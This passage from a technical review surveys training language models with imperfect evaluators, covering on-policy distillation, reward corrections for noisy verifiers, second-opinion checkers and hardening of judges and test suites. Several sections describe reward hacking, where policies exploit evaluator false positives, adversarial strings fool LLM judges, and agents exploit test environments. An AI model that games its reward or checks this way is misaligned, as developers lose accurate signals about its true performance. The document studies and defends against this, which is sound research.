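### A parallel from sampling without training

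A model can also use an evaluator after training, by generating several answers and keeping one that the evaluator accepts. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how evaluator errors limit this method. They used the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers the evaluator accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts at each threshold.

With a very strict threshold, the evaluator accepts few answers of either kind, and the developer has to generate many answers to find one that passes. The accuracy of the accepted answers then depends on m, the slope of the curve near zero false positives. If the model's original accuracy is s and the curve starts at zero, accuracy approaches

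ms / (ms + 1 − s).

An evaluator that accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones is 20 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. Substituting 20 for m, with an original accuracy of 1%, gives an accuracy of 17%, or about one in six, the same as on the hard prompt. Generating more answers cannot raise that accuracy, because the method stops at the first answer the evaluator accepts.

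Small trials do not reveal the limit because accuracy with only a few sampled answers depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the evaluator accepts nearly everything. On GSM8K, judges with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few samples, but a gap between them appeared as the number of samples increased. Dorner and colleagues prove that two evaluators can give identical results up to any chosen sampling budget and then diverge, with one leading to perfect accuracy and the other to zero accuracy.

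The paper includes a theoretical link to training but no training experiments. It shows that as the penalty for diverging from the reference model approaches zero, the best policy under that penalty gives the same distribution of answers as sampling until the evaluator accepts. This assumes the evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same answer. On the hard prompt, such a policy would also be right only one time in six. If the errors are random instead, training can do much better, because an evaluator that rewards a wrong answer once will usually reject it the next time. Real training runs also stop before reaching the optimum, and what the policy learns on one prompt affects its answers to others.

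It is therefore unknown whether early progress in training is equally uninformative about the final true reward. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of a long run to forecast the second, but they forecast success as scored by the evaluator. A developer could not tell from an accurate forecast of that score that the true reward was about to stall.

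## Feedback from a teacher model on every token

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model provides feedback on rollouts from the student, which is the policy being trained. At each position in a rollout, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, and the optimiser moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Let S(a | c) be the probability that the student gives token a after prefix c, and T(a | c) the teacher's probability. In the usual form, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REVO*, also use, the loss at each position is

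KL(S ‖ T) = sum over all tokens a of S(a | c) × log[S(a | c) / T(a | c)].

The full loss sums this over the positions in each rollout and averages over rollouts the student has just generated. It is zero when the two models' predictions match at every position.

Summing over the vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so many developers score only the token the student wrote. Its score is log(T/S), where T and S are the probabilities the teacher and student gave that token. Suppose the student gave a plus sign a probability of 80% and wrote it, while the teacher gave it 10%. The score is log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08, and the update makes the plus sign less likely after that prefix. If the student had instead written a minus sign, which it gave 20% and the teacher gave 90%, the score would have been +1.50.

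A negative score doesn't identify a better token. Song and Zheng point out that the update raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. If the teacher favours a token that the student almost never writes, that token's logit therefore rises very little. Some methods also supply the teacher's top choices at such points. Without those choices, distillation has much the same limit as RLVR, in that it mostly reweights what the student can already do.

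### More feedback at little extra cost

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, while a teacher gives a 1,000-token rollout 1,000 scores. Many of those scores have little to do with the problem, because the teacher may just assign a higher probability to "four" than to "4". Still, distillation needs only one rollout per prompt, not a group with mixed results, and a failed attempt at a hard problem also produces an update. However, the loss includes no check on whether the answer is right.

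The teacher adds little time to a training step because it can process a finished rollout in one pass. In *Less is More*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a step with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and 16 rollouts averaging about 1,000 tokens. The student took 180 seconds to generate the rollouts, which was 93% of the total, while teacher scoring and the update took 7 seconds each. A much larger teacher would take longer.

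### Prefixes the teacher would not write

The teacher's probabilities depend on the text so far, and the further a rollout goes, the more of that text comes from the student. Zhou and colleagues measured how this affects a teacher's ability to solve problems. The teacher solved 65.3% of MATH-500 on its own, 62.7% when it had to continue from the first 100 tokens of the student's solution, and only 51.75% when it had to continue from the first 300. The student alone solved 50.95%, so after 300 tokens the teacher had almost no advantage.

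This measures whether the teacher can rescue a solution, which is harder than recognising a bad next token. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by dividing rollouts into tenths and training students on the feedback from one tenth at a time. Early and middle segments helped most, and training on late segments could leave the student worse than before training. The divergence between teacher and student also grew over the course of the rollout.

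Some versions of distillation make late errors more harmful, because they add up all the later scores to decide the update for an early token. The reason for doing so is that an early token affects everything after it. But suppose that the error in the score at position k is random and independent, with standard deviation δk. For a rollout of T tokens, the mean squared error in the first token's total is then

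δ²(1² + 2² + … + T²) = δ²T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6,

or about δ²T³/3. Doubling the length makes it eight times as large. The steady growth of the errors is an assumption, but in a simple navigation task the summed version did become unreliable when teacher and student had been trained to head in very different directions. Scoring each token only at its own position remained stable.

### Stopping after the first part of a rollout

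Since the teacher doesn't need a final answer, developers can stop a rollout early and train on what the student has written. Zhang and colleagues compared full rollouts, with a limit of 15,360 tokens, with rollouts cut to a fixed share of that limit. They also tried a progressive schedule that began with short rollouts and lengthened them during training. Both student models had 1.5 billion parameters, and accuracy is the average over AMC 2023 and two years of AIME problems:

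| Rollout length | R1-Distill student | Training time | OpenMath student | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.8% | 29.7 hours | 73.0% | 39.6 hours |
| Progressive | 55.1% | 10.1 hours | 73.5% | 10.0 hours |
| 50% | 55.1% | 18.1 hours | 73.7% | 20.0 hours |
| 25% | 55.0% | 10.2 hours | 73.9% | 10.4 hours |
| 10% | 53.3% | 5.3 hours | 74.1% | 5.2 hours |

With training rollouts a tenth as long, one student scored slightly above the full-rollout result and the other scored 1.5 points below it. Differences of a point mean little on so few competition problems, but the time savings are large. All the students wrote full solutions at test time.

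Zhou and colleagues stopped rollouts even earlier, after 100 tokens in most experiments. For one pair of models, this gave 65.85% on MATH-500, compared with 62.35% for full rollouts, and each step was 24 times as fast. For another pair, short rollouts raised the student's accuracy from 73.8% to 75.15%, while with full rollouts it never exceeded 5.4%. The collapses and large declines on MATH-500 occurred in pairs whose models divide text into tokens differently. The team had to match the two sets of tokens approximately, which may have contributed to the failures. Most of these experiments updated only a small set of added parameters. When the team trained all the parameters of one Qwen student, full rollouts scored 58.2% and short ones 56.2%.

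Training on only the first tokens of a response is surprisingly effective, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because those tokens contain the plan for the solution. They found that this training also reduced the divergence at later, untrained positions by 30% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that a student only needs a good opening. An untrained student that continued from openings written by the teacher improved only modestly, far less than a student trained on short rollouts.

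Their experiments also show that the student learns the teacher's weaknesses. When the weaker model was the teacher and the stronger one was the student, the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's, even with truncated rollouts.

Truncating rollouts fails when the later part of a task requires something the earlier part does not. In a control task where the policy had to steer around an obstacle, training on the first 25% of each rollout gave a 93% success rate, but training on the first 20% gave 0%. The progressive schedule, which lengthens the rollouts over time, reached 100%. A coding agent that plans, edits and then tests its work may be more like this task than like a mathematics problem, so a developer would be safer using the progressive schedule.

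### Does the teacher favour tokens that lead to correct answers?

A teacher can disagree with a student about style, or about a step that decides whether the answer is right. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, separated the two by finding out where each choice led. At points where the student might write any of several tokens, they let it finish the answer many times after each one and recorded how often it succeeded. The update that would most improve the student's chance of success changes the raw score of token j in proportion to

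S(j) × (success rate after j − average success rate).

Distillation changes it in proportion to

S(j) × (log[T(j)/S(j)] − the average of that quantity).

The team measured the cosine between the two updates, which is +1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. They tested students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters with eight teachers each. Three were larger models, and five were the student itself with a worked solution in its prompt.

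On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the average cosine was only about +0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.83 to 0.91. Part of this spread arises because, when only two tokens are plausible, the updates point in nearly the same or opposite directions, so the cosine is close to +1 or −1. If every branching point had only two plausible tokens, an average of +0.03 would mean that the teacher favoured the better token about 51% of the time.

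That probably understates the teacher's value. Some success rates came from as few as 20 attempts, and their sampling error pulls the average towards zero. Many of the choices also had little effect on success. Agreement was better on rollouts that ended in a wrong answer, where the smaller student's average was 0.044, compared with 0.011 on correct ones. Giving more weight to choices with a larger effect on success raised these figures to 0.110 and 0.046. A teacher seems most useful when the student is failing, so a developer could save computation by giving less weight to the teacher's feedback on correct answers.

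The cosine rose slightly at later positions in the rollout. But answers to BoolQ questions run to about 200 tokens, so most of this test covers positions that Zhang and colleagues would count as early. The rise therefore may not contradict the evidence that feedback deteriorates late in a rollout. Armandpour and colleagues also examined four AIME problems with much longer solutions, but four problems are too few to settle the question.

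### The theory of a noisy expert

If teachers are so unreliable, it is not obvious that asking them about the student's own text is better than imitating their solutions. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove that it can be, under a particular model of the teacher's errors. A clean expert π* always acts well, but the learner has access only to a noisy version:

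π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π*(a | s) + η ν(a | s).

In situation s, the noisy expert follows the clean one with probability 1 − η and otherwise samples an action from a noise distribution ν. The learner aims to match the clean expert.

An offline learner gets complete demonstrations by the noisy expert. To come within ε of the clean expert on a task of H steps, the number it needs in the worst case grows like

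(1 − η)^−(H + 2) × log|Π| / ε,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner is choosing among. The exponential arises because a demonstration includes the consequences of its errors. One mistake can take the expert into situations that the clean expert would never reach, and the rest of the demonstration may then contain nothing useful. If 5% of actions are noise, a demonstration of 1,000 steps is almost never free of errors.

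An online learner acts for itself and asks the noisy expert what it would do in each situation. The expert's mistakes no longer determine what happens next, so an error spoils one answer and leaves the others usable. A number of rounds proportional to

H² × log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

is enough. With 1,000 steps and 5% noise, the exponential factor for offline learning is about 2 × 10²², while H² is one million. With 1% noise the offline factor is only about 24,000, so the online guarantee is no better at that length. If the clean expert is deterministic, however, there is an online method whose requirement doesn't grow with H at all.

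The first online bound assumes that the learner knows the level and distribution of the noise. The method for deterministic experts doesn't need to know them, but the noise must be limited and must not concentrate too heavily on one action. Both results assume that the clean expert is among the policies the learner can choose. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, in discussing related work, that the exponential benefit appears when performance is measured against a clean expert. A student that only has to match its noisy teacher doesn't face the same obstacle.

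The theorem's most doubtful assumption for language models is that η is the same everywhere. This makes the noisy expert as reliable after a student's mistake as on the expert's own path, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that a real teacher becomes less reliable as the student's text accumulates. The theorem shows why feedback on the student's own text can be valuable, but not that a given teacher can provide it.

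The experiments by Sriraman and colleagues also support a modified method more than standard distillation. In one task, a small model added 31 numbers, and the expert produced a random token 20% of the time. Once the text contained an error, all the expert's later tokens were random. The student learned nothing from imitation or standard on-policy distillation in more than a million interactions. It reached perfect accuracy with the team's method, in which the student writes its most likely token at each step instead of sampling, which keeps accidental errors out of the prefix. In a second test, on grade-school mathematics, the noisy teacher's accuracy was zero, and the student made progress with only one version of the new method.

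### Frozen rollouts

If teachers are less reliable on text unlike their own, fresh rollouts could become worse training material as the student changes. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, compared fresh rollouts with frozen ones. Before training, they sampled one answer from the student to each of about 14,000 mathematics problems, had the teacher score the answers once, and reused them throughout. The loss was the same as in ordinary distillation, and the student's probabilities were still updated at every step. The frozen rollouts often gave better results than fresh ones, whereas in reinforcement learning developers mostly accept old rollouts for speed.

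At the end of training, frozen rollouts had the higher accuracy for 14 of 17 student–teacher pairs. For the other three, they were 0.1 to 2.6 points behind. The size of the difference depended on how similar the models were at the start. The team measured this by comparing the 64 tokens that each model considered most likely at every position and calculating the share that appeared in both lists. These six pairs show the range:

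| Student | Teacher | Initial overlap | Frozen minus fresh, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 63.4% | +13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B Instruct | 62.5% | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | +1.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 79.7% | +1.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −2.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | Its mathematics specialist | 89.3% | −0.1 |

Across all pairs, the correlation between overlap and the advantage of frozen rollouts, averaged over training, was −0.73. But all nine pairs with overlap below 64% had a Qwen3 student, so some of the correlation could come from a peculiarity of that family.

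Frozen rollouts also take much less compute. For one pair they took 5.0 GPU-hours, compared with 56.8 for fresh ones, but the fresh rollouts could be four times as long. With equal length limits, fresh rollouts took 2.3 times as much compute for that pair and 4.5 to 7.6 times as much for two others.

Zhao and colleagues blame changes in fresh rollouts during training. In 15 of the 16 pairs they examined, the fresh rollouts became 7% to 113% longer than the frozen ones. Students also began second-guessing their results. One frozen rollout found the hundreds digit of a sum in 5,688 tokens. A later version of the student found the same digit but kept rechecking it, and reached the 16,384-token limit without giving an answer. The teacher then has to score thousands of tokens of a kind it would rarely generate. Frozen rollouts can't deteriorate in this way, and they contained a larger share of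 tokens to which the teacher assigned a higher probability than the student did.

Two further tests show that the results depend on more than freezing. Frozen rollouts from the teacher did worse than frozen rollouts from the student, so it also matters whose text the student learns from. The results therefore don't contradict the noisy-expert theorem, whose offline learner learns only from the expert's text. When the initial student was a base model that wrote poor solutions, fresh rollouts did better than frozen ones.

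Another test is harder to reconcile with the work on truncation. Zhao and colleagues trained on only the first quarter of each frozen rollout, using more rollouts to keep the number of tokens the same. The student learned more slowly and finished with lower accuracy than with complete rollouts. The frozen rollouts were short, so the teacher's feedback on their later parts may have been more reliable than its feedback on the end of a long fresh rollout. The best place to stop probably depends on where the teacher's feedback starts to fail, which varies between teacher-student pairs.

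A developer can also reuse rollouts for a while and then replace them. In *REVO*, the student draws a new token at each stored prefix, and the teacher scores that token instead of the old one. This gives current feedback on the student's next choice without generating a whole rollout, although the prefix is still old. Across three pairs of models, REVO with 50 rounds of generation matched or beat standard distillation with 200.

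### Letting the teacher influence the rollout

Frozen rollouts keep the text close to what the student wrote at the beginning. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, continue to generate fresh text but steer it towards the teacher. They choose each token from a mixture with probabilities proportional to

S(a | c)^(1 − η) × T(a | c)^η.

Here η is the teacher's influence, not a noise level. When η is 0, the student generates the text alone, and when it is 1, the teacher does. If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the teacher gives them 10% and 90%, an η of 0.2 lowers the first token's probability from 60% to about 47%. The student's probabilities still matter a good deal, but the student is less likely to start a continuation that the teacher gives low probability.

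Running both models for every token would be slow, so the team trained a third model to imitate the mixture. On eight mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 35.37%, compared with 28.46% for standard distillation. Its answers were 41% shorter, and training took about 13% longer. Giving standard distillation twice as many updates per batch raised its score by only 0.13 points, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the gain was 1.46 points.

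Standard distillation was a weak baseline here because its students nearly always wrote until they reached the length limit. An earlier method, in which the student writes alone but is trained toward a similar mixture, scored 31.06% with answers almost as short. Mixing during generation therefore adds closer to 4 points for the larger student. These students were base models, for which frozen rollouts did badly, so a mixture may be most useful when a student's first attempts are too poor to reuse.

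### Critiques from weaker models

All these methods need a teacher that can improve the policy, usually a stronger model. For the most capable policies there may be no stronger model, and a weaker one would make a poor judge of hard answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the weaker model the easier task of writing critiques. The strong model answers a question, the weak model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't need to solve the problem, because the critique can simply suggest checking a condition or a boundary case.

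A critic that solved only 40.0% of AIME problems itself raised a stronger model's first-try accuracy on them from 71.7% to 75.0%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, first-try accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 83.8% to 90.4%.

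To study misleading critiques, the team took critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and applied them to other answers to the same question. On GPQA with four attempts, the score was 68.2% with these critiques and 74.8% without critiques. With 16 attempts, the scores were nearly equal, at 83.3% and 83.8%. On IFEval, however, even the worst critiques produced scores well above those without critiques, which suggests that much of the benefit there came from having a second try. The team didn't test revision without a critique, so it is unclear how much the critic's comments contributed.

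Jin and colleagues then used critiques to train the strong model, which acts as its own teacher. With the critique in its prompt, the model gives a probability for each token of its original answer. The student is the same model without the critique. The team kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. The method therefore still depends on an evaluator that can recognise a correct answer, and such an evaluator may be unavailable on the problems where weak critics would be most valuable.

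On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% and then fell to 39.3%, while the training loss roughly quadrupled. The team suggests that a critique can point a scientific argument in a useful direction without giving good guidance on every token, and that precise reasoning needs both.

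## Repairing the signal

Developers who know that an evaluator makes mistakes can try to make its feedback more accurate by correcting the rewards mathematically, adding a second evaluator, retraining the first, fixing the tests and labels it uses, or obtaining a small number of reliable checks. Researchers have tried most of these safeguards against only one kind of error. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

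### Correcting the reward

If the errors are random and the developer knows both error rates, simple arithmetic removes the bias. Let r be the reward that the evaluator gives and r* the reward that an error-free evaluator would give. A wrong output (r* = 0) earns FP on average and a correct one (r* = 1) earns 1 − FN, so

average of r = FP + J r*.

Subtracting FP and dividing by J gives a corrected reward whose average is r*:

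corrected reward = (r − FP) / J.

The earlier evaluator, with a J of 0.7, accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones. An accepted output now gets 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. The evaluator accepts correct outputs 80% of the time, so they average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, while wrong outputs average 0.

The correction fixes the average reward but increases the variance. The variance of the corrected reward is FN(1 − FN)/J² for a correct output and FP(1 − FP)/J² for a wrong one. In the example, a correct output's reward has a standard deviation of 0.57. If FP is 40% and FN is 50%, J is 0.1, so an accepted output gets +6 and a rejected one gets −4. A correct output still averages 1, but the standard deviation rises to 5, so developers need many more rollouts to estimate the average reliably.

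Ordinary GRPO would also cancel the correction. It standardizes rewards within each group, so subtracting the same number from every reward and dividing the results by another leaves the advantages unchanged. In the earlier group of eight with two accepted rollouts, the advantages are +1.73 for accepted rollouts and −0.58 for rejected ones, with or without the correction. Developers therefore have to apply the correction after normalization or change the normalization.

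*Noise-corrected GRPO* changes the normalization. One version uses Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The other divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. The software computes this estimate from the variance of the corrected rewards, after subtracting the part that the errors added. If the policy in the example succeeds 40% of the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.48. Half of that comes from the errors, which leaves 0.24, the variance of error-free rewards at that success rate. In a small group, the variance estimate is rough and can be negative, so the software sets a minimum.

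The team flipped correct verdicts at random on GSM8K and trained two small models with Dr. GRPO. Some of the results were:

| Policy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Uncorrected | Corrected | Error-free rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
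| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50.2% | 54.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 35.0% | 38.5% | 65.7% |

Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with error-free ones. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularization, but a simpler explanation could be that it changes the effective penalty and learning rate. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the false-positive rate, so in the Dr. GRPO version every advantage is its uncorrected value divided by J. A developer could get the same update by leaving the rewards uncorrected, multiplying the penalty for drifting from the reference model by J and dividing the learning rate by J. The error-free run kept the original settings, and might also have improved with a weaker penalty and a higher learning rate.

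The correction restores the size of the push toward correct outputs, which matters when a penalty opposes that push, but it does not identify which rewards were wrong.

With real reward models, the developer has to estimate the error rates. To do this, the team set aside 20% of GSM8K's training problems, about 1,500, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. Correction then raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points, with the largest gain for Llama-3.2-1B trained with AceMath-7B-RM. On programming problems with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. The number of labelled examples needed to estimate J to within a given percentage grows as 1/J², so the worst evaluators need the most examples. Altered answers may also be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes, in which case the estimated false-positive rate is too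 low.

One control suggests how much the results vary by chance. Correcting the rewards but keeping ordinary GRPO normalization should, by the paper's argument, have no effect. In three comparisons, accuracy differed from uncorrected training by −3.7, −0.3 and +0.8 points. The largest drop probably reflects differences between runs, since the updates should have been identical, though the paper takes it as evidence that the correction needs both of its parts. The full correction gained only 2.2 to 2.8 points in the same three comparisons. Still, it came out ahead in all 25 comparisons in the main results, which would be very unlikely if it had no effect.

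### A correction that needs only one error rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call the unbiased reward a backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. The idea is to weight outputs so that the correct ones average zero. A weight of FN for an accepted output and −(1 − FN) for a rejected one has this property:

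average for a correct output = (1 − FN)FN − FN(1 − FN) = 0

average for a wrong output = FP × FN − (1 − FP)(1 − FN) = −J.

As long as J is positive, the update shifts probability from wrong outputs to correct ones. The false-positive rate affects only the size of this shift, so the developer doesn't need to know it. The method also doesn't divide by J, so the weights stay between −1 and 1 even when the evaluator is poor. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version converged faster than the backward one and was more stable under heavy noise. The two weights differ by 1, as the original rewards do, so subtracting a group mean would cancel this correction too.

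To estimate the false-negative rate during training, the team has a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule checker rejected, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 rollouts, all of them correct. The small model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejections and finds that six were correct. That implies about 60 correct answers among all the rejections, so the checker has missed 60 of 460 correct answers, or 13%. Because the estimate comes from fresh rollouts, it can follow changes in the policy, unlike a rate measured before training.

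Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on an answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over using a rule checker's rewards were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Neither correction works well when labels are wrong. Even when Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rate, it did no better than standard GRPO on a dataset where half the labels were the model's own wrong answers. On the database questions that human annotators had labelled badly, models trained with it finished 5.1 to 16.3 points behind models trained on corrected labels, and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS did significantly worse than with standard GRPO.

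J is close to 1 on a correctly labelled question but zero or negative on a mislabelled one. A correction based on average J treats both the same, so it cannot reverse the harmful updates. To reverse them, the developer would have to know which labels were wrong, and could then fix the labels instead.

### Asking a second evaluator

Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so one remedy that takes little compute is to have a second model check only the rejected answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do this. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs a single verdict. Larger language models labeled the 159,000 training examples, half of which were correct answers that a rule checker might reject.

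The small model's second opinion makes better use of rollouts the developer has already generated. Early in one training run, the rule checker found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts, but larger models judged that only 35% had none. The other 15% had a correct rollout but produced no update. Consulting the small model added only 6% to the training cost. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict was too slow to be practical.

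Xu and colleagues trained two policies on 5,000 questions, with these results:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rule checker | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule checker | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
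| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions the team chose because their answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gains would be 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training questions also favoured TinyV, because the team selected ones where the rule checker had already rejected correct answers. But the team used the same rule checker to score the other three benchmarks. Training with TinyV puts less pressure on a policy to write answers in the form that checker expects, so those scores may understate what the policy learned.

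Developers sometimes avoid false negatives by training only on questions with simple numerical answers. When Xu and colleagues trained policies this way on a different dataset, the policies scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, well below those trained with the rule checker alone on questions whose answers are harder to check. Training without complicated answers may well make a policy worse at producing them, though the datasets also differed in other ways.

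A second evaluator that can only overturn rejections will add some false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported. On a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time, a second evaluator that wrongly accepts 2% of the rejected answers would reward about two wrong answers for every correct one. Requiring both evaluators to accept an answer reduces false positives but rejects more correct answers. If each evaluator independently accepted 5% of wrong answers, only 0.25% would pass both. Language models often make the same errors, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

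### Why a more accurate evaluator may add little

A hybrid of a rule checker and a model gave a similar benefit but added more training time. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Huang and colleagues, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. *xVerify* (2025) describes a model that classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule checker, but using it for rewards improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

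One reason may be that policies adapt to the evaluator. In the *xVerify* experiments, a policy learned to box its final answer, as the rule checker required. Once a policy writes answers in the expected form, an evaluator that can parse other forms has fewer errors to correct.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't measure whether a policy can exploit the evaluator. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a fine-tuned judge that generated its verdict as text, and the training reward diverged from the true reward around step 450. Simple patterns fooled such judges in up to 77.9% of cases. Judges that classified answers without generating text resisted these patterns.

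Greater accuracy can matter much more when the initial evaluator is poor. Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner and colleagues used language models as evaluators on programming problems, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter evaluator and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. In *VerifyBench*, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A developer whose evaluator already gets most verdicts right probably has less to gain from a better one, unless the policy can exploit the remaining errors.

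### Training a judge on what fooled it

If a judge accepts empty or meaningless answers, a developer can collect examples, label them as incorrect and train the judge on them. Li, Wu and Liu did this in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searching the judge's own output distribution for short strings that made it approve a wrong answer. These strings pushed the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper limit, since more realistic additions to an answer fooled judges based on Llama 27.5% to 58% of the time and judges based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23% of the time.

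The team then trained the judge on the strings, updating only a small set of added parameters. Gupta and Joshi report that over ten GRPO runs, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The average fell much further because a few runs with the original judge had produced very many false positives. On two datasets, eight runs with the original judge had collapsed because of false positives, and none did with the retrained judge.

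But a new search found strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. An exploit tends to spread only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average output, so a string with a 31% acceptance rate should die out on a prompt where half the outputs earn a reward. On a hard prompt where only 5% do, even a string accepted 8.75% of the time could spread. The judge can also accept a string every time on some problems even when the string's average rate is low. The training experiment tested only one policy with one judge, so nobody knows how long a hardened judge would resist other policies.

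Zhao, Liu and colleagues used a simpler method to address the flaw they had discovered. They cut responses short, labelled the fragments as incorrect and trained a judge on them. The judge then accepted the empty answers on their list only 0.1% of the time. They tested the judge on fixed answers, without training a policy against it.

Programs have to be hardened differently. For Helff and colleagues' logic problems, a stricter checker also tests the answer on an equivalent version of the problem with the objects renamed. A general rule still works on the renamed version, but listing labels fails. With this checker, the training reward stayed close to the true reward. Such a check takes little compute, but someone has to understand the loophole and design a test for it.

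*VeriGate* (2026) limits when an exploitable evaluator affects the reward. Using a process reward model as the main reward had lowered one small policy's GSM8K accuracy from 71.1% to 31.2%. VeriGate instead uses a program that checks the final answer, and adds the process reward model only when every rollout in a group has failed. This avoided the reward hacking and gave some feedback on groups that would otherwise have produced none. It does not correct any errors made by the answer checker.

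### Fixing test suites

A developer can also remove errors before training begins. Zhang's audit before training, which used 16 programs per problem, was a good predictor of where the original tests would later reward programs that failed the extended tests. The rank correlation was 0.80, and 0.79 after controlling for problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false positives.

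Choosing where to work this way takes only 4,000 rollouts, 16 programs for each of 250 problems. However, the audit needs a stronger set of tests for comparison, which many developers don't have. The stronger tests can be wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests in the main experiment and could confirm that only 47.6% were wrong. In the two other model families, the shares were 45.4% and 62.8%. Switching to the extended tests barely changed what the models learned, so the main benefit in that experiment was a more accurate training reward.

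Automatic repair looks more promising when each proposed fix has to pass a check. In Rajan's audit, most of the extra tests that language models wrote were defective. But Gupta and Joshi report that a repair loop running code in isolated containers fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60 in total. For agents that use tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that hardening the environment cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. That experiment measured finished models, so it doesn't show how a policy would respond during training.

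### Replacing wrong labels during training

Rechecking labels by hand works but is laborious. For their 600 database questions, Zhu and Kang had one author propose each correction and a second verify it independently. They repeated this until the two agreed, and brought in another author for two disputes.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the policy correct labels as it improves. They divide wrong labels into inactive and active ones. The policy never produces the inactive labels, so they only waste rollouts. It sometimes produces the active ones, and training then reinforces them.

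Early in training, the policy's accuracy rose at a similar rate on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and the two diverged only later. The team explains this by shared parameters, since learning to solve correctly labelled problems also helps with the others. In their simplified theory, the correct answer to a mislabelled problem gains on the wrong label if

γ(1 − ρ)G_c > ρG_n,

where ρ is the share of wrong labels, G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the updates from correct and wrong labels, and γ measures how much learning carries over between problems. If the updates are equally strong and γ is 0.5, the correct answer gains as long as fewer than a third of the labels are wrong.

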